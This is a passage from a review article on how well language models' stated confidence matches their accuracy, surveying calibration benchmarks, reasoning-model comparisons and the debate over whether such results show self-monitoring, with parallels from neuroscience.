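| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
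| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Someone who picks one of four options at random and always says 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. The last five models in the table did worse than that. This baseline is harder for some models to beat than for others. A model that always states its own accuracy $a$, like model A in the first section, has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.1875 at an accuracy of either 25% or 75% and higher anywhere in between. Claude Opus 4.1 would have scored 0.220 by saying 67.3% every time. It scored 0.191,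 so its stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right, even though it scored worse than the random guesser. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than they would have by always stating their own accuracy, which would have given them 0.244 and 0.247.

The same calculation shows a difference between the two leading models. If each model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.143 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 0.182. Claude's actual stated confidence improved on that score by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040, but Gemini made up the difference by getting more questions right. The volunteer's confidence improved on the equivalent score by 0.103, more than either model's.

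ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are separate qualities, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score that comparison comes down to an unrounded difference between two scores of 0.103. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point better: both got about 69% of the questions right, and their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213.

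The prompt supplied the number 25 for a guess, so a model that gives 25% on an unknowable question may only be following instructions. The strongest models did give 25% on these questions but answered correctly far more often than that, which suggests that the options were not all equally plausible. The researchers scored a refusal as a random guess at 25%, so an overconfident model would have improved its score by refusing. Some models refused to quote copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions.

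### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, following an analysis plan they had committed to in advance. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This left 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions, 995 science questions, 173 SAT reading questions, 86 logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT), 751 questions about lifespans, and 1,790 ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, for the models to judge. For every set but the last, the prompt asked the models to reason before answering. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option.

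Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but these averages combine overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated an average confidence of 86%. On the SAT questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time and stated an average confidence of 76%. On the SAT and science questions, all the models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident or close to it.

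Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy signal which changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If a model's confidence stays around 85% whatever the question, it will be too high on a hard test and too low on an easy one, even if the model has no general bias towards optimism. The average overconfidence of nine points therefore depends partly on the choice of questions, and a test with more SAT passages would have produced a smaller average.

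The SAT and LSAT questions differ in more than difficulty, so the group built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model predicts the age at which he will die and gives its confidence that the prediction is within 5 years of the true age. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age, or the permitted error, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

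The researchers do not have to mark these guesses right or wrong, because they can compute how likely each one is to be right from US government life tables. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr),$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from $a$ to $i$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of dying is 0.15 at 90, 0.17 at 91 and 0.19 at 92. For a woman who has reached 90, a guess of 91 with a permitted error of one year is right with probability 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19, or about 0.43. A model that states 43% for this guess is exactly right. On ordinary questions nobody can check a single confidence this way.

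A question is easier when the best possible guess is more likely to be correct. The models stated higher confidence on easier questions, but their confidence rose less than the true probability did. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

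### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often trying alternatives and backtracking. Michael and colleagues classified five of the models they tested as reasoning models and six as chat models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Reasoning models also stated their confidence in finer steps, with 61% of their values being multiples of five, compared with 91% for chat models. Their guesses about lifespans were hardly more accurate than those of chat models, so accuracy does not explain the difference in calibration.

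Recall of the life tables might explain the reasoning models' advantage. The researchers used another model as a judge and found strong signs of specific table values in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 71% of the questions, and in o3's reasoning on half. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs on only one question and still had an ECE of 0.040, so recall can't be the full explanation. The advantage did not extend to every task. Claude Sonnet 4, also in the reasoning group, had the worst result of any model on the ready-made answers, stating 96% confidence on average when 52% of them were true.

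*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two sets tested factual recall, and four contained harder multiple-choice questions. The models reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On one recall set, GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

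Qwen3 would be the ideal test because it can answer with or without long reasoning, and the paper reports a large gain when it reasons. But the reported results for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical, to three decimals on every dataset, to those for a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error. Yoon and colleagues obtained better evidence by showing ordinary models three examples of long reasoning to imitate. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 from 0.714 to 0.784 while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%.

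They also edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and asked for its answer and confidence again:

| Reasoning supplied (TriviaQA) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
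| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives that the model considered and rejected harmed calibration most. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was because it almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and the answers it gave 95% were usually right.

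Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, seem to contradict the findings above. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five public question sets and found that the models were generally overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% when they were wrong. They also varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned, and concluded that models become more overconfident when they reason more deeply.

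Their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the two models and all the datasets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because at least one GPT-4 response had been wrong, more reasoning barely improved accuracy and raised ECE.

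On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, Mei and colleagues found that ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the rise means that both models became more confident in their wrong answers. That is bad for a user who gets one of those answers, but it doesn't show that confidence became less informative, because confidence in the right answers may have risen by more. The group reported ECE and the largest gap in any bin, neither of which measures discrimination.

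Most of the disagreement comes from the groups making different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared long reasoning with ordinary step-by-step answers, while Mei and colleagues compared more long reasoning with less. When Yoon's group forced their models to continue by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. GPT-5's results on ConfidenceBench look similar. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort, but the difference between standard and high effort is well within the variation between runs. Some long reasoning seems to help, and adding more helps mainly when it leads to more right answers. The choice of scores also made the disagreement look larger. Differences between the models may matter too, since o3-mini's confidence in wrong answers rose much more than Claude's, but none of these studies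 ran the same models through both comparisons.

### Equal accuracy, different calibration

ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises, so it is useful to compare equally accurate models. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) did this by using smaller models, damaging part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, storing its weights at lower precision, or giving it documents containing the evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. Those with partial or outdated memory were much more overconfident than those that had no relevant knowledge or reasoned from supplied evidence.

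In a rough parallel, ConfidenceBench found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when asked for particular words from well-known books, which it may have partly memorised, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. If this holds generally, the dangerous questions for a user are those on which a model has learned something incomplete or out of date, rather than the most obscure ones. A single calibration score for the model won't show which questions these are.

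### Results on the newest models

The two models that led ConfidenceBench had large calibration errors on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and 2,500 made the final set. The exam's calibration error resembles ECE but uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50 points, the same error as if it had stated 96% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46 points. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the error. An outside investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could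 be incorrect.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models on two tasks. In the first, each model gave 102 answers in a quiz on reading charts. In the second, models searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each.

| | Charts: average confidence / accuracy | Documents: average confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
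| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% / 97.1% | 98.5% / 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% / 97.1% | about 92% / 89.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts but is far too overconfident on the documents. Its confidence hardly changed between the two tasks, so it looked calibrated on the charts because they were easy. Fable 5 looks underconfident on the charts and is nearly calibrated on the documents. The document scores probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because the automatic marker rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

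In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to predict its own success on a far harder task, research mathematics. The model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. Its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with proofs formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The average stated probability was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513.

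The model ranked the problems by its chance of settling them much better than it estimated those chances. AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 3 of the 8 problems to which it had given probabilities between 80% and 89%, compared with 2 of the 42 below 60%. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. Part of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. It picked those that looked most solvable, and such a selection will include many whose chances it had overestimated. The model also made its forecasts before any attempt, when it had no finished proof to assess.

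### How far a user can rely on the number

When GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence, its accuracy was about 97% on charts and 83% on documents. Someone with marked answers to similar questions can correct for this, as a developer could for model B. Without marked answers, the ranking of the confidences is usually a safer guide than their values. Khaitan and colleagues found that the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more were over three times as likely to yield a solution as the rest. Most of the 17 remained unsolved, but the ratings could still help a mathematician choose which conjectures to work on.

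LifeEval shows especially clearly that a good match between stated confidence and accuracy does not reveal how the model arrived at its confidence. An actuary with a life table could state the right confidence for every guess in the test without knowing anything about the model that made it. A model can do the same by recalling mortality rates and calculating, so even a correlation of 0.94 does not require the model to monitor its own thinking.

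## The argument that stated confidence is indirect evidence of self-knowledge

Ji-An and colleagues object that studies of stated confidence are too indirect to reveal metacognition. They write that earlier research has often looked at what models output without probing the neural processes behind it. They argue that this "emphasis on verbalized responses" makes it hard to separate the first-order computations that do the task from "potential second-order monitoring mechanisms". They are referring to the confidence studies by Tian and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, and to *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* by Guoqing Wang and colleagues (2025).

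The objection is about what the evidence can show. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that models lack second-order monitoring. Later in the same paper, they grant that models can state their confidence and can predict in advance whether they will answer a question correctly.

They use an example from work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic to show why a model's own account may not be enough. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the largest whole number no greater than 5 × √0.64, the steps it described matched its internal computation. When it was asked to explain how it had added 36 and 59, it described steps it had not used. Internally, it had relied on many mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. Someone who saw only the text could not have told which explanation was accurate.

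Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model has the kind of self-knowledge at issue only if some process in it monitors its own processing.
2. A study of stated confidence records the question, the answer, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right.
3. Processes that involve no such monitoring can produce the same pattern in these records.
4. If two explanations predict the same observations equally well, the observations give no reason to prefer either.

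A good match between confidence and accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model monitors its own processing. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Ji-An and colleagues do not defend in detail. That premise could be true in at least four ways.

### Reading off the signal that chose the answer

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and each answer depends on a single number, $x$. This number is +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model answers yes if $x$ is positive and no if it is negative, so it is right 84.1% of the time.

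Now let the model report "high" confidence when $x$ is more than 1 away from zero, in either direction, and "low" confidence otherwise. Over 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" confidence | 500 | 23 | 95.6% |
| "Low" confidence | 341 | 136 | 71.5% |

If the model states 95.6% for "high" and 71.5% for "low", it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is 0.725, well above the average of 0.627 that GPT-4 reached with Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt. It could do better still by stating the exact probability that each answer is right, which is

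$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x|}}.$$

This gives a confidence of 50% when $x$ is 0, 88% when it is 1 or −1, and 98% when it is 2 or −2. Calibration stays perfect and AUROC rises to 0.80. No second process examines the choice. The value of $x$ determines both the answer and the confidence, and training could supply the rule for converting $x$ into a percentage.

In a language model, the obvious counterpart of $x$ is the answer probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the confidence stated by Google's Gemma 3 27B. At least in that model, stated confidence is not simply the answer probability put into words. A signal deeper in the network could still determine both the answer and the stated confidence.

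A model that based its stated confidence directly on $x$ would have a limited kind of self-knowledge. It would have privileged access to something about its own state, because $x$ is internal to the model and an observer who saw only the question and answer would not know its value. This access would not require a second-order process.

### Reading difficulty from the question

A model can get the same scores without using any internal signal. Suppose a test has 523 easy questions, of which the model gets 95.6% right, and 477 hard ones, of which it gets 71.5% right. If the model recognises which questions are easy and states the matching percentage as its confidence, its ECE and AUROC are the same as in the example above. Anyone else who knows the model's record and can recognise an easy question could get the same scores by assigning those percentages to the model's answers.

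*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that heuristics of this kind can raise measured metacognition whether or not a model is aware of what it knows. Such heuristics seem especially easy to use on some of the tasks where models do well. The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions studies in which models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did, for instance when predicting American football results, though the samples were small, often under 50 items. A forecaster who knows that one team is much stronger has good reason to be confident without any insight into their own thinking.

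*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each of the two models would answer correctly. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results, whether or not it saw the answers. Qwen even predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, so general ability mattered more than whether a model was predicting its own results. This is good evidence that much of what predicts correctness is available to other models, but weaker evidence that models have no private signal, because the training may have taught both models to rely on cues that work for any model.

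Researchers can control for question difficulty by having a model answer the same question several times. If the model is more confident when it is right, difficulty can't explain the difference, but the wording of its answers still could.

### Repeating how people express confidence

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models state high, round numbers because people do. Liu and colleagues report the broader view that a model's apparent metacognition is a by-product of reproducing complex patterns from its training data.

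Imitation easily explains why a model states 90% confidence, but not why it does so more often when it is right. To produce that pattern, the model would have to imitate something that varies with correctness. For example, people may write more confidently about familiar facts than obscure ones, and a model that had learned this pattern would also tend to be more confident about the facts it had seen most often. Its confidence would then depend on the topic, much as it does when a model estimates difficulty from the question.

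Steyvers and Peters note that people and language models tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They mention training data as a possible reason for the shared overconfidence. The resemblance is consistent with models imitating people, but it might also arise if people and models each monitor themselves imperfectly.

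### Judging the answer as anyone's text

A model can also assess its answer as it would assess a stranger's. Xiong and colleagues' self-probing prompt requires this by presenting the answer in a new chat as a "possible answer". A model that writes "Sydney" and then rates it at 20% may have checked the answer against what it has learned about Australia. In that case, it has evaluated the result of its processing without monitoring the processing itself.

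Self-assessment is harder to separate from the assessment of a stranger's text in language models than in people. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the internal state at each point depends only on the text up to that point. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this when they put a model's earlier answer back into the prompt, because the model reaches the same state as if it had just written the answer. It would also reach that state if someone else had written the same words in the same place. Any advantage a model has in judging its own answers must therefore come from having the same network produce and assess them. This could also be a disadvantage, because a network that has learned a falsehood may accept it again when it checks.

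Research on self-prediction gives some support to the idea that models judge themselves as an outside observer would. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. When the models saw a record of their past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. This research covers behaviour in general and not confidence in particular answers, where a model might have more information to use. However, earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues, as Steyvers and Peters describe it, suggested that models can predict their own behaviour better than another model's, which some researchers took as a sign of privileged access.

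Each of the four explanations would have trouble with a different result:

| Where the confidence comes from | Could an outsider do the same? | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that chose the answer | Only by measuring the signal | Confidence separates right from wrong answers when the signal is equally strong |
| Difficulty of the question | Yes | Confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question |
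| Human ways of speaking | Yes | Confidence stays accurate on topics where people's confidence is misleading |
| Judgement of the text | Yes | The model judges its own answers better than an equally able model does |

### First-order and second-order theories of confidence

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about confidence in animals and people. According to first-order theories, the same signal determines both a decision and the confidence in it, as $x$ does in the example. According to second-order theories, confidence comes from a further computation that evaluates the decision using information partly separate from that signal.

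*Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) reports an influential experiment on the first-order side. Two monkeys watched a display of moving dots and judged which of two directions the dots were moving in. This was harder when fewer dots moved together or the display lasted less time. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and only a right answer earned a drink. On half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone, offering a guaranteed drink about 80% as large.

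The monkeys chose this sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. They probably weren't just judging difficulty from the display, because when they declined the sure bet, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials where it wasn't offered. This was also true when the researchers repeated identical patterns of dots, so the monkeys must have been using something inside them that varied from trial to trial. The model in the example would show a similar improvement if it took a sure bet whenever its confidence was "low", answering 95.6% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 84.1% overall.

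Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in a region of the parietal cortex where activity reflects the evidence for each direction. The neurons fired strongly before a monkey chose one target and weakly before it chose the other. When a monkey later took the sure bet, the neurons had fired at an intermediate level, even before the sure bet appeared. Chance fluctuations in firing also helped to predict the bet after the researchers controlled for motion strength. Kiani and Shadlen concluded that one process of accumulating evidence could explain both choice and certainty, which removed "the need to resort to metacognitive explanations". They left open whether an animal's awareness of being uncertain might draw on the same signals.

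Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found further support in larger recordings from the same region. They used activity just before a monkey moved its eyes to predict whether its choice would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.72. These monkeys had no way to report confidence, so the result shows that the activity contained this information but not that the monkeys used it.

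Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out the rival theories in a common mathematical form that closely resembles the example. In their first-order model, the same $x$ determines both the choice and the confidence. If $x$ is 0.3, the output is yes, with 65% confidence. The model always picks the option that $x$ favours, however weak the signal, so its confidence never falls below 50% and it can't produce a judgement that the choice just made was a mistake.

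People often realise they have made a mistake, sometimes immediately after pressing the wrong button. The simplest extension that allows for this is what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional model, in which more evidence arrives after the choice. Suppose a second sample of −0.8 follows the original 0.3. The total is then −0.5, and confidence in the original "yes" drops to 27%.

In their second-order model, confidence depends on a separate signal, $y$, and on the choice itself. For a right answer $d$ and a choice $a$,

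$$P(d \mid y, a) \propto P(d \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, d).$$

The first factor is what $y$ indicates about the right answer. The second lets the system use its own choice as evidence, because a system that is usually right would probably not have said yes if the answer were no. Suppose that $y$ is as noisy as $x$ but independent of it. If $y$ is 0, it favours neither answer, but the choice alone justifies 84.1% confidence. If the system said yes and $y$ is −1, its confidence falls to about 42%, so it judges that it was probably wrong.

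Error detection therefore rules out the simplest first-order model, but it does not establish the second-order model, because a postdecisional system can also detect errors. Fleming and Daw found that the two can be distinguished by whether making a choice affects confidence, which it does only in the second-order model. They cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. People's confidence separated right from wrong judgements better when they gave it after deciding than before. The same comparison would be less decisive for a language model, because its answer is also text that it can assess.

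As a stimulus gets stronger, people tend to become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. All three models in Fleming and Daw's simulations produce this pattern, so it does not by itself indicate self-monitoring. The simulations are a worked-out precedent for the argument's third premise, since they show quite different processes producing the same relationship between confidence and accuracy.

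### Can language models detect their own errors?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to test the prediction about errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and got 75.5% of them right. The researchers then showed Gemma each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it rejected about a third of its errors. When it was allowed to answer again, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

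Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order model could not reject its own answer, since its confidence would always be highest for the answer it had chosen. That reasoning works for a choice between two options but is less secure for open questions. Suppose a model gives its best guess a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 over dozens of other names. The probabilities it used to choose the guess already imply that the guess is probably wrong. A first-order model could therefore reject its own answer, though it could not prefer a different one.

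The results for the wrong answers are more convincing. Token probabilities did not predict which of these answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.737). Both the stated confidence and the rejections must have depended on something that the token probabilities did not capture.

This could still be an ability to judge text, because Gemma can clearly recognise wrong answers that it did not write. The researchers also asked it to check such answers, and used $d'$ to measure how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 means no separation. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question. The lower score on its own answers does not show that Gemma is worse at judging itself, because its own errors are the wrong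 answers it found most convincing and so are likely to be the hardest to catch.

A second-order theory is compatible with the similarity between judging oneself and judging others. Fleming and Daw treat evaluating one's own choice as the same kind of inference as evaluating another person's, except that one person's $x$ and $y$ are usually more closely related than the signals of two different people. If $x$ and $y$ were identical, the second-order model would reduce to the first-order one and could no longer detect errors, so a useful monitor has to be partly independent of the process it monitors.

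Whether Gemma's checking counts as self-knowledge depends on how strictly one reads the first premise. A model that evaluates its own answer has a second-order process in the broad sense, because it assesses the result of a first-order one. But if self-knowledge requires access to how the model produced the answer, the behavioural results do not establish it.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that evidence about human confidence is indirect too. Psychologists rely on what people say and do, and with animals they have only behaviour. Steyvers and Peters give the example of rats that wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly, which researchers treat as a report of confidence. They also cite a theory that people's confidence comes from how consistently candidate answers come to mind. If that is right, human confidence has something in common with the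 consistency of a model's sampled answers.

This reply has some force, because Ji-An and colleagues contrast language models with a human brain in which distinct neural mechanisms support the two levels, and the neuroscience is less settled than that. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviewed research on confidence and error monitoring and concluded that both rely on further processing within the systems that made the original decision.

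But researchers who study people have evidence from brain damage and brain stimulation as well as verbal reports. Fleming and Daw describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed a visual task as well as other people but whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of a nearby region changed people's confidence without changing their performance. These findings show that confidence can change while the ability to do the task stays the same, which a correlation between confidence and accuracy can't show. The comparison with people therefore supports both using language models' reports and looking for similar evidence inside the models.

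A different reply is that indirect evidence can still be informative. The fourth premise applies only when an observation is equally likely under two explanations, which is seldom the case. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model monitors itself, and expects an AUROC above 0.7 from 80% of models that monitor themselves and 50% of those that don't. A score above 0.7 should raise their estimate from 50% to 62%, and a lower score should reduce it to 29%. A good score is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring, and it becomes stronger when the experiment rules out one of the alternative explanations.

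The objection also doesn't show that models have no second-order process, because an experiment that can't separate two processes can't show that one of them is missing. In Fleming and Daw's theory, for example, the first-order model is a special case of the second-order one, so a second-order system whose two signals were almost identical would behave almost exactly like a first-order system.

Finally, the objection is less fair to Wang and colleagues than to the other two groups, because their paper aimed to separate metacognition from task ability. They adapted a ratio from psychology that, as Liu and colleagues describe it, compares how well confidence predicts failure with how well the model does the task. The ratio reduces the influence of ability on the result, but it doesn't show that separate mechanisms produce the answer and the confidence. In the psychological version, a model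 that stated the exact probability implied by $x$ would score 1, the value for an ideal observer, even though a single signal had produced both its answer and its confidence.

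## Stated confidence compared with other signals of uncertainty

If a model's stated confidence were its answer probability put into words, the two would rank its answers in the same order. An answer given at 90% would always have a higher probability than one given at 70%, even if both stated figures were too high. Researchers can test this by collecting both signals for the same answers. They can also look for patterns that are impossible for answer probabilities, such as nearly 100% confidence in each of two mutually exclusive answers.

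### Probabilities of "true" and of knowing

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. One of the signals it used was P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when judging its own answer.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than discrimination. On tasks with short answers, the model did better when it saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The list showed which answer recurred, so the model may have been using information about its own consistency that the researchers had put in the prompt.

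P(True) measures a model's confidence in a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a signal about the model itself, so they trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and added an extra output to the model, which they trained to predict how often it would be right. They also tried having the model state this as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the extra output. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated the questions it mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task.

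P(IK) might still measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, the group trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right:

| Who got the question right | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty can't produce this pattern, but the differences are only about six points. The researchers also trained both models to predict each model's results. Model B predicted its own results better than Model A predicted them (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A's. These findings support self-knowledge slightly more than those of *Generalized Correctness Models*, which found no such advantage in two larger models.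 Both sets of results come from training on marked answers, so neither shows what a model would state without that training.

### Which signal discriminates better?

In their review, Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find token-based measures better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. They take this as a sign of a gap between what models represent internally and what they express. The study they cite is by Xiong and colleagues, who called the difference in performance narrow and gave the example of an AUROC of 0.605 for a token-based method and 0.522 for stated confidence.

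A token-based measure also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used the one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues to collect answers and stated confidences from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They kept those answers and confidences fixed and computed each answer's probability, corrected for length, after different preceding texts. In one version the answer followed the bare question, and in another it followed the prompt that had produced it.

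| Average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to discriminate much better than answer probability when the probability is measured after the bare question, but the result reverses when it is measured after the original prompt. The two ECE values for answer probability are almost equal by coincidence. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question, usually far below accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always above accuracy.

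The original prompt is the natural one to use when testing whether a model reports its own answer probability, because the model wrote its answer under that prompt. On that comparison, Kim and Kang's results support the review by an AUROC difference of 0.055. But a rough readout of the answer probabilities would also have a lower AUROC. If a model rounded them to 90% or 95%, it would lose some of their ordering even if it used no other source.

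### How closely the two signals agree

Measured correlations between stated confidence and other signals of uncertainty range from near zero to strong. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in machine translation. It found little or no rank correlation between them in the two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Aya 23, although the two kinds of signal performed similarly.

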